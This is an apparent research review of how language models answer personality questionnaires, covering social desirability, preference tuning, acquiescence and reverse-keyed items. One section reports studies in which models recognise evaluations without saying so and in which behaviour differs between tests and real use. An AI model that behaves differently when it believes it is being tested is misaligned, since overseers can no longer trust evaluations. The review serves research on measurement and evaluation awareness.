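Models were far better at identifying what an item measures. They were given an item, the questionnaire's name and a list of its traits, and had to pick the right trait. The average model's F1 score was close to 1, the score for matching every item to its trait. Han and colleagues classify this as memorisation, but a model can connect talkativeness with extraversion just by understanding the words, without having memorised the questionnaire.

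In the more technical option-scoring task, the model had to write down how many points each answer earns, reversing the order for reverse-keyed items. Most of the newer models made few mistakes.

Llama 3.1 405B did worse than guessing, with an average error of 2.29 points, and 2.25 on the Big Five Inventory. A model that scored every item backwards would be off by 4, 2, 0, 2 and 4 points on the five options, or 2.4 on average, so Llama 3.1 405B apparently reversed nearly all the items. It may have listed the scores in the wrong order, since it did much better than chance when it had to choose an answer that would produce a given score.

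### Hitting a target score

That last task is the most relevant to social desirability. The prompt gave the model an item, the trait and a target score (the lowest, middle or highest), and the model had to choose the answer that would earn that score. On a 5-point scale, random answers miss a target of 1 or 5 by 2 points on average and a target of 3 by 1.2 points, so the guessing baseline is an average error of (2 + 1.2 + 2) / 3, or 1.73 points. On a 6-point scale, it is 2.17 points.

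GPT-5 missed its targets by 0.10 points on average. Nearly all of its error came from the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and it hit every target on the Big Five Inventory. GPT-4.1 nano, the weakest model on this task, missed by 1.21 points.

Han and colleagues expected models that had memorised a questionnaire's wording and scoring to be able to steer their scores. The models could steer, but memory for the wording seems to matter little. Qwen3 235B restored only 14% of the masked keywords in the Big Five Inventory and still hit every target on it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 restored 67% and missed by 0.46 points. The prompt also supplied some of the knowledge by naming the trait and telling the model to apply reverse-coding where necessary. With that information, a model that understands an item can choose the answer that moves its score towards the target, so rewriting the items may not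 prevent steering.

### From ability to use

None of the five tasks measures whether a model knows which answer people approve of. A model can work out how to score 1 on neuroticism without knowing that people prefer a low score. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* provides better evidence. Across nine models, instructions produced large shifts toward the desirable end of ordinary rating scales, so the models must have been able to tell which end was desirable. A more direct test would have models rate the desirability of each answer, as Edwards's judges did, and compare their ratings with people's.

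These experiments also leave open whether models use this knowledge without being asked. In the target-score task, the prompt requested a particular score, so a successful answer shows that the model follows instructions and can produce the requested score. Han and colleagues describe the ability as strategic, but they leave to future research whether models manipulate their answers in an ordinary test.

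Contamination could also distort scores without any bias toward socially approved answers. As Han and colleagues point out, a model may reproduce the profile that the scientific literature leads it to expect, completing a familiar kind of text as O'Malley's models may have done with the complete health questionnaires. Where the published average is well short of the most approved score, a model that reproduces the literature should score near the average, while one biased toward approved answers should score closer to the approved end.

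### Recognising a test without mentioning it

AI safety researchers usually call test awareness "evaluation awareness", and most of their evidence comes from tasks other than questionnaires. They consistently find that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release. When AISI asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it raised the possibility unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%, so counting only unprompted remarks would have suggested that awareness had fallen.

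Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap between six models' internal activations and their written answers. They compared activations on prompts that mention a real user and prompts that mention an AI evaluator, and used the difference as a direction that represents being tested. Projecting other prompts onto this direction separated benchmark questions from ordinary chats in every model. At the best layer, the separation exceeded 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal barely predicted which answers showed it.

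In their reasoning, the newest models often raise the possibility that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers the institute's recent tests of models before release. In one of them, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. The figure appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. A model may consider this possibility without believing it, or believe it and still behave as usual.

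Anthropic's audits come closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the audits count a transcript only if readings of the model's internal state connect its suspicion of a test to a choice it makes. This was true of 43% of transcripts from Mythos 5.2 and 36% from the earlier Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

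It is not obvious whether recognising a test makes a model behave better or worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often metagame, meaning they reason about the evaluation itself. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were trying to look good when tested. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model thinks the test is for, and the different job descriptions in the Dark Triad experiment also suggest this.

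Telling a model that it is being tested can also change its behavior for reasons that have little to do with the test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave 35 models harmful requests with different introductions. Saying that a grader would assess the response lowered compliance by 4.8 percentage points on average, and saying that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. Because these opposite messages had nearly the same effect, test awareness alone can't explain the first result. The batch-size experiment did not compare its explicit cue with a statement that the answers were for real use.

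Nayan and colleagues also found that some models which seemed to detect evaluations were mainly detecting their format. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.644 on ordinary transcripts, where chance is 0.5, but 0.491 once the researchers varied the format and purpose of the prompts independently. A questionnaire's list of statements with a rating scale is also a very recognisable format, so a model might respond to it without representing that anyone is assessing the model. Only one of 15 correlations across the study's measures of detection, behaviour and control over the internal signal was significant, so a high score on one measure is weak evidence of a high score on another.

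### The missing causal test

No study appears to have altered a model's internal representation of being tested while keeping the prompt the same, and then scored its questionnaire answers. This would be the most direct way to find out whether test awareness changes the answers.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) introduced a method for raising or lowering test awareness by editing a model's parameters. Donnelly and colleagues note that the effects on safety-related behaviour differed between models in both size and direction. Heidari and colleagues used steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes. Steering toward evaluation increased how much models mentioned being tested by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0–3 scale.

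In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) steered eight models toward and away from states such as happiness and boredom, and had the models rate themselves on those states from 0 to 9. Reversing the direction of steering moved the average rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points, depending on the state. Changes to a model's internal state can therefore alter its self-ratings even when the conversation stays the same.

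Researchers could use the same method to study test awareness in Llama 3, which had the second-largest shift in the batch-size experiment and has public parameters. If awareness causes the shift, steering the model toward evaluation should make its single-item answers more socially desirable, and steering it toward ordinary conversation should shrink the shift in batches. If consistency with earlier answers causes the shift, steering should make little difference.

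*Don't Ask* also shows which controls the experiment would need. In two models, Martorell and Bianchi compared the effects of their steering with those of 20 random directions of equal strength, and only four of the eight effects were larger than all the random ones. A rating can evidently change because steering disturbs the model in general. Asking for a rating also shifted the model's internal state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and asking about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as much. Researchers would therefore have to check the model's representation of being tested both before it reads the item and when it answers.

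If researchers steered a model along a direction meant to capture test awareness and its questionnaire scores did not change, the result would be hard to interpret. The direction might capture test awareness poorly, so the scores could stay the same even if awareness does affect them. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations, but none of their methods did so reliably. It would help to show first that the same steering changes how often the model identifies the questionnaire as a test when asked separately.

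## How training for preferred answers moves and narrows scores

A model can describe itself favourably without noticing that it is being tested, because its training rewarded a pleasant manner. Language models begin as base models, which have learned only to continue text. Developers turn most of them into preference-tuned models by training them to give replies that people, or a model of people's preferences, rate highly. Several researchers have given questionnaires to both versions of the same model to see how this training affects the scores.

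### From preferred replies to a pleasant self-description

Raters compare two or more replies to the same request and choose the better one. Training then makes replies like the chosen one more probable. In the standard mathematical form of this training, the ideal result is

p_after(y) ∝ p_before(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where p(y) is the probability of reply y, r(y) is its reward, and β (beta) sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. The sign ∝ means "proportional to".

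Training on preferred answers can change a model's questionnaire scores even if none of the training requests is a questionnaire. When a user is rude about a mistake, most raters will prefer a patient reply to an irritated one, and when a user panics, they will prefer a calm reply. After training on many such choices, the model mostly writes like a patient, calm helper. When it then answers a questionnaire, disagreeing with "I worry about things" fits that manner, though this step from manner to self-description is the least certain. Developers can also influence the answers more directly because, as Meyer and colleagues point out, they deliberately shape their models' dispositions and publish specifications of the personality they intend.

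Training can affect many traits together. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a model that had learned an invented word in training. Without the word in its instructions, the model scored low on all three Dark Triad traits. With it, all three rose to near the top of the scale, agreeableness and conscientiousness fell, and neuroticism and extraversion rose.

A small invented example shows why scores would narrow as well as move. Suppose a model rates the statement "I am patient with people", and training makes each step up the 5-point scale twice as likely, relative to the step below, as it was before:

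| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 15% | 25% | 30% | 20% | 3.35 | 1.24 |
| After | 1.4% | 4.3% | 14.3% | 34.3% | 45.7% | 4.19 | 0.93 |

The answers pile up at 5 because the scale has nothing higher, so the spread shrinks as the mean rises.

### A standing profile and a reaction to a test

The desirability shift d from the formula in the first section can have two parts, d = s + t. The standing part, s, is present whenever the model describes itself. The test part, t, appears only when the model detects that it is being assessed. As with a human response style, s counts as bias only if it makes the description less accurate.

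The batch-size experiment of 2024 measured a change in the model's reaction to being tested. The same tuned model answered under both conditions, so any shift that tuning had caused across all its self-descriptions cancelled out. The difference between a base model and its tuned version includes both that general shift and any test reaction that tuning has added. A tuned model that scores higher on agreeableness may be agreeable in every self-description, or may only have learned to look agreeable on questionnaires.

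In that experiment, GPT-4 answered single items near the midpoint, which suggests a weak standing profile, unless those answers were just a default. Several later models, described below, gave very desirable answers even to single items. A standing profile is therefore more plausible for them, although even one statement with a rating scale can look like a test.

### Base models and their tuned versions

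In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six base models with their tuned versions. The models came from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families and had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model answered every item of the Big Five Inventory and a self-regulation questionnaire 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

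A logistic regression then predicted from the trait scores whether a set of answers came from a base model or a tuned one:

| Trait | Coefficient | p-value | Change in the odds of "tuned" per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 | below 0.001 | × 4.4 |
| Agreeableness | 0.74 | 0.041 | × 2.1 |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | 0.003 | × 0.30 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.61 | 0.089 | × 0.54 |
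| Extraversion | −0.12 | 0.739 | × 0.89 |

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that tuned models typically score about 1.5 standard deviations higher on openness, half a standard deviation higher on agreeableness and one standard deviation lower on neuroticism. They found no significant change in extraversion or conscientiousness.

The directions of the changes are better supported than their sizes. A logistic coefficient describes how the odds change with one trait while the other traits stay fixed, as the last column of the table shows. It roughly equals a difference in standard deviations when there is only one trait, the scores are normally distributed and both groups have the same spread, but this analysis used six correlated scores and the groups' spreads differed. The result for conscientiousness also does not show that its average stayed the same, because the other traits in the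 model could have accounted for an increase. The result for agreeableness is only just significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.44.

Base models are also an awkward baseline because they often fail to answer in the requested format, and one that answered partly at random would score near 3 with a wide spread. Any tuned model that consistently gave socially desirable answers would then look more desirable and more stable, even if the base model's scores didn't measure any real trait.

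Tuned models varied less. The reduction was significant for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism, but not for agreeableness (p = 0.54), one of the traits that tuning seems to raise. *The Personality Illusion* gives the average reduction for the Big Five as 40.0% in its text, but its chart caption reports falls of 60–66% in the median absolute deviation, so the exact size is unclear. Part of the spread comes from temperature. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) found that neuroticism and extraversion scores changed with temperature across six models.

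This is the spread among one model's answers to different prompts and runs, and it need not match the spread between models. Two tuned models could remain far apart, with one always scoring 3.2 and the other 4.6.

Tuning also linked self-regulation to more traits. In the tuned models, higher self-regulation scores went with higher openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and agreeableness, and with lower neuroticism. In the base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness were reliably associated with it. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues interpret this as a more consolidated personality, though they also found that the self-reports predicted behaviour poorly. The same pattern would appear if the tuned models generally leaned toward approved answers, and did so more strongly in some models or prompts than in others.

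### A second comparison with a better baseline

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, got around the problem of badly formatted answers. They read off the probability that each model assigned to every numbered answer option, averaged over two orders of the options, and gave the base and tuned versions the same plain prompts. Agreeableness on the Big Five Inventory rose in all four pairs:

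| Model pair | Change in agreeableness, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.24 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +0.34 |
| Gemma3-4B | +0.76 |
| Gemma3-27B | +0.90 |
| Average | +0.56 |

These differences are in points on the 5-point scale, so they are easier to interpret than the logistic coefficients. They also vary by model. Benevolence and universalism, two values from the Portrait Values Questionnaire, rose by an average of about one point on a 6-point scale, but hardly changed in Qwen2.5-7B.

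In the same study, Song and colleagues rewrote the items to make their subject less obvious, and the results bear on s and t. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the original values questionnaire, the value an item measures explained 42% of the variation in base models' item scores and 61% in tuned models'. On the rewritten items, it explained 45% for both. Some of what tuning adds therefore seems to depend on recognising what an item is about. The evidence is weak, because there were only four pairs (p = 0.0625, the lowest value the test can give with four) and the Big Five items showed no consistent pattern.

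The models' ordinary replies did not consistently change in the same direction, which suggests that tuning did not simply make the models kinder. Song and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to a fixed set of replies to real users' questions, after human raters had linked the replies to traits and values. Agreeableness, benevolence and universalism rose in 11 of 12 comparisons on the questionnaires, but in only 7 of 12 on the realistic replies, where the average change was zero. Tuning changed the realistic profiles in similar ways across the four pairs, but these changes did not match those on the questionnaires. *MTI* (Jeong, 2026) reports a similar result for a single Llama 3.1 pair. Tuning altered the model's sensitivity to context, its compliance and its resistance to pressure, but not its sociality, meaning the attention it gave to relationships without being asked.

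### Scores at the end of the scale

A ceiling effect occurs when scores pile up at the top of the scale, so differences beyond it go unrecorded. Individual answers are better than the average for detecting one, because an average of 4 could come from a model that always answers 4 and has room to go higher.

*SAC* (Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 163 IPIP items covering 16 traits, with one item per prompt. Average scores ranged from 4.60 to 4.90 for warmth and from 4.60 to 5.00 for emotional stability. *SAC* describes distrust, anxiety and emotionality as 2 or below in all three models, but Claude scored 2.20 on anxiety and GPT-4o scored 2.50 on distrust. Other approved traits scored much lower than warmth and emotional stability, with friendliness ranging from 3.2 to 3.8 and gregariousness from 2.2 to 3.0.

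Some of the answers can be reconstructed from the published figures. Warmth and emotional stability have ten items each, so Claude's 4.90 on warmth must be nine 5s and one 4. The study lists the variance as 0.30, but that is the standard deviation of those answers, and the other entries are also consistent with being standard deviations. On that basis, all three models gave the most approved answer to at least eight of the ten items on both traits, and Gemini did so on all ten for emotional stability. This is a ceiling effect, though in only three models and on a few traits.

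Song and colleagues found similar cases among eight tuned open models, again with one item per prompt. Qwen3-30B scored 5.00 on agreeableness and Qwen2.5-72B scored 5.00 on conscientiousness, with no variation between items. But OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B scored only 3.67 and 3.94 on agreeableness, and the larger model scored 3.25 on neuroticism, slightly above the midpoint.

### Models that report neuroticism

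Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) got very different results in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*. They gave 11 questionnaires to 22 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Almost all the models scored high on neuroticism on the Eysenck Personality Inventory, an older yes-or-no questionnaire. Many also scored high on hostility. Warmth averaged only 39 out of 100 on a separate 16-trait questionnaire, whereas the warmth scores in *SAC* would be 90 or more on such a scale.

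The models reported faults, but 18 of the 22 also had elevated scores on the Lie Scale of Eysenck's inventory, which counts claims to unlikely virtues much as the Crowne–Marlowe scale does. Most models also described themselves as securely attached to other people. A single tendency toward desirable answers cannot explain why they gave approved answers on some subjects and disapproved answers on others.

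The choice of models explains part of the difference between the studies. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6-Luna had the lowest neuroticism scores, and GPT-6-Luna scored about 91 out of 100 on emotional stability. Both GPT-OSS models gave relatively undesirable answers here and in Song and colleagues' study, and they were among the four models without an elevated Lie Scale score. But Qwen3-235B scored 4.67 out of 5 on agreeableness in one study and had the highest aggression score in the other, so something besides the model must matter.

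Fedorinina and colleagues prompted each model with "You are a human taking a psychological questionnaire" and asked for the first answer that came to mind. Most people worry more than a chatbot usually appears to, so a model playing a person should report more neuroticism than one describing itself. The models' explanations of their answers often described simulating a hypothetical, balanced person. These explanations fit the instruction, but they may not reflect how the models arrived at their answers. Models also scored high on anxiety in the health questionnaires discussed earlier, where they played a random member of the public.

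All 24 neuroticism questions in Eysenck's inventory count "yes" toward the trait, so a tendency to say yes would raise the score. That tendency cannot explain the whole pattern, because most Lie Scale questions count "no" toward the score. The choice of questionnaire can also affect scores by itself. In *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025) gave five models reworded versions of several questionnaires. The models' neuroticism scores were between 3.0 and 3.4 on the Big Five Inventory, but between 1.8 and 2.5 on the IPIP-NEO, another Big Five questionnaire.

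Fedorinina and colleagues used questionnaires and prompts only in Russian, so language remains a possible cause that can't be separated from the others with these data. Giving the same models Eysenck's inventory in both Russian and English, with and without the instruction to be human, would isolate the effect of language.

The study still rules out the claim that all tuned models present themselves as calm and warm. Meyer and colleagues give another reason to doubt it, because their 56 tuned models clustered near the trait midpoint.

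### How strong the claim is for each trait

The table compares the eight models tested by Song and colleagues with the five tested by Bhandari and colleagues. All scores are on 5-point scales. The Mini-IPIP is a 20-item Big Five questionnaire.

| Trait | Song: Big Five Inventory, range (mean) | Bhandari: Big Five Inventory | Bhandari: IPIP-NEO | Bhandari: Mini-IPIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 3.67–5.00 (4.54) | 3.8–4.0 | 4.2–4.5 | 3.9–4.5 |
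| Openness | 4.20–4.80 (4.55) | 3.9–4.6 | 3.6–4.3 | 3.2–4.5 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.00–5.00 (4.49) | 4.0–4.8 | 4.0–4.4 | 2.7–3.7 |
| Neuroticism | 1.94–3.25 (2.40) | 3.0–3.4 | 1.8–2.5 | 1.6–2.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.25–4.50 (3.95) | 3.0–3.9 | 3.8–4.2 | 2.0–3.8 |

The evidence that training shifts scores is strongest for agreeableness. English-language scores are consistently high, some models reach the maximum, and both comparisons of base and tuned models point to an increase after tuning. It is still safer to call the scores "high" than "at the ceiling", and the low warmth scores in Russian show that a different setting can remove the effect.

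Openness is usually high too, though no model in the table reaches 5. It had the largest coefficient in *The Personality Illusion*. The score depends on which part of openness the items cover. In *SAC*, liking for complex ideas scored at least 4.6, while imagination scored between 2.5 and 3.4.

Conscientiousness is high on the two longer questionnaires and ordinary on the Mini-IPIP. There is little evidence that preference tuning raises it.

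In English, models usually score low on neuroticism, though not at the minimum. Emotional stability in *SAC* is the main example of answers clustering at the approved end of the scale. Tuning probably lowers neuroticism, but neuroticism scores depend more on the questionnaire than scores for any other trait except conscientiousness, and the Russian study found the opposite profile.

The extraversion results give the claim almost no support. Scores are moderate, and tuning had no significant effect on them. Of the 22 models in the Russian study, 12 scored as introverted and 10 as extraverted.

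## Acquiescence and what reverse-worded items reveal

Reverse-keyed items show whether a respondent tends to agree with statements regardless of their content. Many language models fail this check more badly than people do, and some of them tend to disagree instead.

### Early measurements

In 2023, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a 50-item IPIP questionnaire and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had filled it in online. They flipped the reverse-keyed answers in the usual way and defined a respondent's agree bias as

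a = (mean score on forward-keyed items) − (mean flipped score on reverse-keyed items)

Someone who responds to the content should get about the same score from the regular and reverse-worded items, so their agree bias, the difference between the two scores, should be close to zero, as it was for the average person. A program that answers 5 to everything would score 5 on the regular items and 1 on the reverse-worded ones, an agree bias of 4. GPT-4's agree bias was 0.6, higher than that of 89% of people but not significantly different from the human distribution. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both reached 1.5, which was significantly different (p < 0.005). Sühr and colleagues suggested that preference tuning might be responsible, since human raters may favour models that agree with them.

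Two years later, Daniel Braun's *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* reached a different conclusion. Braun asked five models questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version offered two labels, for example whether a contract clause was "valid" or "void". Other versions asked "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" or "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, switching from the neutral version to the "agree" version increased the number of answers rejecting the first label by 29% to 187%, the opposite of what acquiescence would produce. Braun concluded that the models tend to answer "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

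The published counts do not support a general lean toward "no". The "agree" and "disagree" questions are opposites, so a consistent model should say yes to exactly one of them for each text, or 50% of the time overall. Each model answered 3,394 English questions in each version:

| Model | "Yes, I agree" | "Yes, I disagree" | Share of "yes" across both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
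| Mistral Small 24B | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

Four of the five models said yes too often, and GPT-4o was almost balanced. Braun got the opposite result for the "disagree" question by comparing the "no" answers to that question, which accept the first label, with the neutral answers that reject it. The neutral version is also an uncertain baseline because it always listed the same label first, and a model may prefer whichever option comes first.

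Some of the excess "yes" answers could still come from models misreading an awkward question, and judging contract clauses is very different from describing oneself. The study is therefore weak evidence about personality questionnaires in either direction, but its data illustrate why it helps to compare answers to opposite questions directly.

### Separating the trait from the bias

Meyer and colleagues apply the same comparison to rating scales. They use the formula from the first section, with trait level θ, directional bias b and scale midpoint m:

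x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Averaging over many items makes the noise, ε, small. Setting k to +1 gives the mean answer to forward-keyed items, F, and setting it to −1 gives the mean answer to reverse-keyed items, R, before any flipping:

F = θ + b

R = 2m − θ + b

Subtracting R from F removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. Solving for each gives

estimated trait = m + (F − R) / 2

estimated bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

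On a 5-point scale, the agree bias that Sühr and colleagues measure equals F − (6 − R), or F + R − 6, which is twice the bias in this model. Their results correspond to a bias of 0.3 points for GPT-4 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2.

The table applies the formulas to four invented respondents who answer agreeableness items on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Respondent | Forward mean | Reverse mean | Estimated trait | Estimated bias |
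|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees too readily | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Consistently desirable | 4.8 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Answers 4 to everything | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Lukewarm about kindness, firmly against cruelty | 4.2 | 1.0 | 4.6 | −0.4 |

The first respondent endorses kind statements and also many unkind ones. Half the difference between the means is 0.4, so the trait is 0.4 above the scale's midpoint of 3, at 3.4. Half their sum is 3.8, which is 0.8 above the midpoint, so the bias is 0.8. Using only forward-keyed items would give an agreeableness score of 4.2, while using only reverse-keyed items would flip their mean of 3.4 to 2.6 and make the respondent seem rather disagreeable. The gap between the two scores is always twice the bias, so a test designer can make such a respondent look warm or cold by choosing how many items of each kind to include.

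The second respondent passes the check perfectly. It may really be very agreeable, or it may have a trait level of 3 and move every answer 1.8 points toward the approved end. That shift raises F by 1.8 and lowers R by 1.8, so it adds 1.8 to the estimated trait and nothing to the estimated bias. This limit of balanced keying, described in the first section, is consistent with the shift that remained when Salecha and colleagues reversed every item. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that their method counts any desirability bias as part of the trait.

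Desirability can also affect the bias estimate. The fourth respondent consistently agrees moderately with kind statements and never agrees with cruel ones, yet it appears to have a habit of disagreeing. The formulas assume that a reverse-keyed item is as easy to reject as a forward-keyed item is to endorse. If the reverse-keyed items describe more shocking behaviour, that difference alone may explain a negative bias.

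The limits of the scale also make it harder to separate trait from bias. With a trait level of 4.8 and a bias of 0.8, the forward mean should be 5.6, but the scale stops at 5. The reverse mean would be 2.0, so the formulas would give a trait of 4.5 and a bias of 0.5, both too low.

### Differences between 56 models

Meyer and colleagues used this model to study why language models differ from one another on psychological tests. They tested 56 instruction-tuned language models, including 46 open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and 10 proprietary ones, among them versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Each took a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with nearly equal numbers of forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items for every trait. Each also took 24 tests of attitudes to risk, some of them questionnaires and others tasks such as choosing between lotteries. That makes 29 instruments,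 counting each Big Five trait as one. For comparison, the study used Big Five answers from 20,993 people and risk-test results from another 1,507.

The main analysis correlates F with R across respondents. People who say they worry a lot tend to deny keeping their cool, so when trait differences dominate, the correlation is negative. When differences in bias dominate, respondents who give high answers to one set of items also give high answers to the other, and the correlation is positive. The results for people and models have opposite signs on every trait:

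| Trait | 20,993 people | 56 models | 51 models, without constant answerers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

The last column leaves out five models that gave the same number for all 300 items. Most were small, but one had 30 billion parameters.

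The correlation can be converted into a share of variance. If trait and bias are independent, the covariance of F and R is the bias variance minus the trait variance. With noise averaged away, each mean has a variance equal to the sum of the two. The correlation ρ (rho) is then the difference divided by the sum, and rearranging gives

bias share = bias variance / (trait variance + bias variance) = (1 + ρ) / 2

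Bias accounts for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of the differences between people. These percentages are calculated directly from the correlations, so they do not independently confirm the first result. For the 51 models whose answers varied, the formula gives about 78–87%, so the models that gave constant answers account for only a little of the effect.

Apparent acquiescence could instead reflect difficulty with negation, since a model that overlooks the "not" in a reverse-keyed item would agree with it by mistake. Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis without the reverse-keyed items that contain a negation, and the correlations changed by no more than 0.08.

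Some models lean toward answers that are too high and others toward answers that are too low, and each model's lean is fairly stable across similar instruments. Meyer and colleagues argue that this counts against tuning as the cause, because training a model to please users should make it agree more. Their argument rules out a uniform push toward agreement, but tuning could still affect different models differently. The study did not include base models, which could settle the question.

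A model that favors one end of the scale may also be favoring a position in the list of options. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that scores on tests of sexism, racism and morality were acceptably reliable when items were reworded or their punctuation changed. Reliability dropped significantly when the response options were reordered, and Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B were particularly inconsistent. For models like these, "prefers the last option" may be a better description than "tends to agree". Reversing the option order for every item would help distinguish the two, since only a model that prefers a position should switch to the opposite end of the scale.

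### Reversed items and apparent consistency

Across the 29 instruments, Meyer and colleagues compared the proportion of reverse-keyed items with the average correlation between items, on which Cronbach's alpha depends. The two were almost perfectly negatively correlated in models (−0.95), but less strongly in people (−0.41).

On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 and alphas from 0.85 to 0.96, which most psychologists would regard as excellent. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero and some alphas were negative, as low as −0.52 on one behavioural task. People were far more consistent than the models on balanced instruments, though less consistent on the others.

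A ten-item test shows how bias alone can produce this pattern. Suppose models differ only in how readily they agree, and this makes the raw answers to every pair of items correlate at 0.6. If all ten items are forward-keyed, the average correlation is 0.6 and alpha is 0.94. Now suppose five are reverse-keyed. Scoring flips the answers to those five, so the 25 pairs that combine a forward-keyed and a reverse-keyed item correlate at −0.6, while the other 20 pairs stay at +0.6. The average falls to (20 × 0.6 − 25 × 0.6) / 45, or about −0.07, and the test no longer appears reliable. If the models differed in the trait itself, the average would stay above zero, because the scored answers would correlate positively whichever way the items were keyed.

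Meyer and colleagues checked the relationship under ten testing conditions, varying whether models saw earlier items, how they extracted the answers, and the order of the options. The correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Splitting the models at the median size of 7.5 billion parameters made almost no difference. An alpha from a mostly forward-keyed questionnaire is therefore very weak evidence that a group of models has the trait. Many published reliability figures for models come from questionnaires with few or no reverse-keyed items.

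The risk tasks don't ask for self-descriptions, but a model that always picks option B will still look adventurous if B is usually the risky lottery. Replacing questionnaires with behavioural tasks therefore doesn't protect against directional bias unless the designers vary where the risky option appears.

### A large share of a small total

Bias can account for most of the differences between models for two reasons. The models may be heavily biased, or they may hardly differ in the trait. Suppose that two groups have the same bias variance, 0.09, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.3 points:

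| | Bias variance | Trait variance | Bias share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with large trait differences | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.09 / 0.69 = 13% |
| Group with small trait differences | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.09 / 0.11 = 82% |

Members of the two groups are equally biased, but the shares resemble those of people and models in the study. A share of 81–90% is therefore not enough to show that models are more biased than people, and we need to look at the size of the bias.

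Meyer and colleagues averaged the absolute bias over 14 instruments with both kinds of item. The least biased model scored 0.15 and the most biased 0.99, with a mean of 0.48 for open-weight models and 0.23 for proprietary ones. The average human profile scored 0.09. Because the instruments have different answer scales, these numbers are only comparable with each other and should not be read as points on a 5-point scale. Still, the high shares are not purely a matter of arithmetic, since open-weight models in particular show a much larger bias than the human benchmark.

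That benchmark averages the answers of thousands of people, which makes them look less biased than they are. Meyer and colleagues use the average to remove noise, but averaging also cancels real biases, because one person's habit of agreeing offsets another's habit of disagreeing. A model counts as a single respondent, so its biases aren't cancelled in this way.

Comparing models with individual people makes their bias look milder. On the Big Five questionnaire, the typical proprietary model was about as biased as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, about twice as biased on openness and extraversion, and in between on neuroticism. This comparison errs the other way, because noise in one person's answers can look like a small bias. A fair estimate for proprietary models probably lies between the results of the two comparisons.

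The figures for proprietary models suggest that small trait differences between models matter a great deal. On two traits, these models' bias was no larger than people's, yet their forward-reverse correlations remained well outside the negative range found in people. If the models had differed in agreeableness as much as people do, a bias of that size should have left the correlation clearly negative. Meyer and colleagues had only ten of these models, too few to draw separate statistical conclusions about the correlation.

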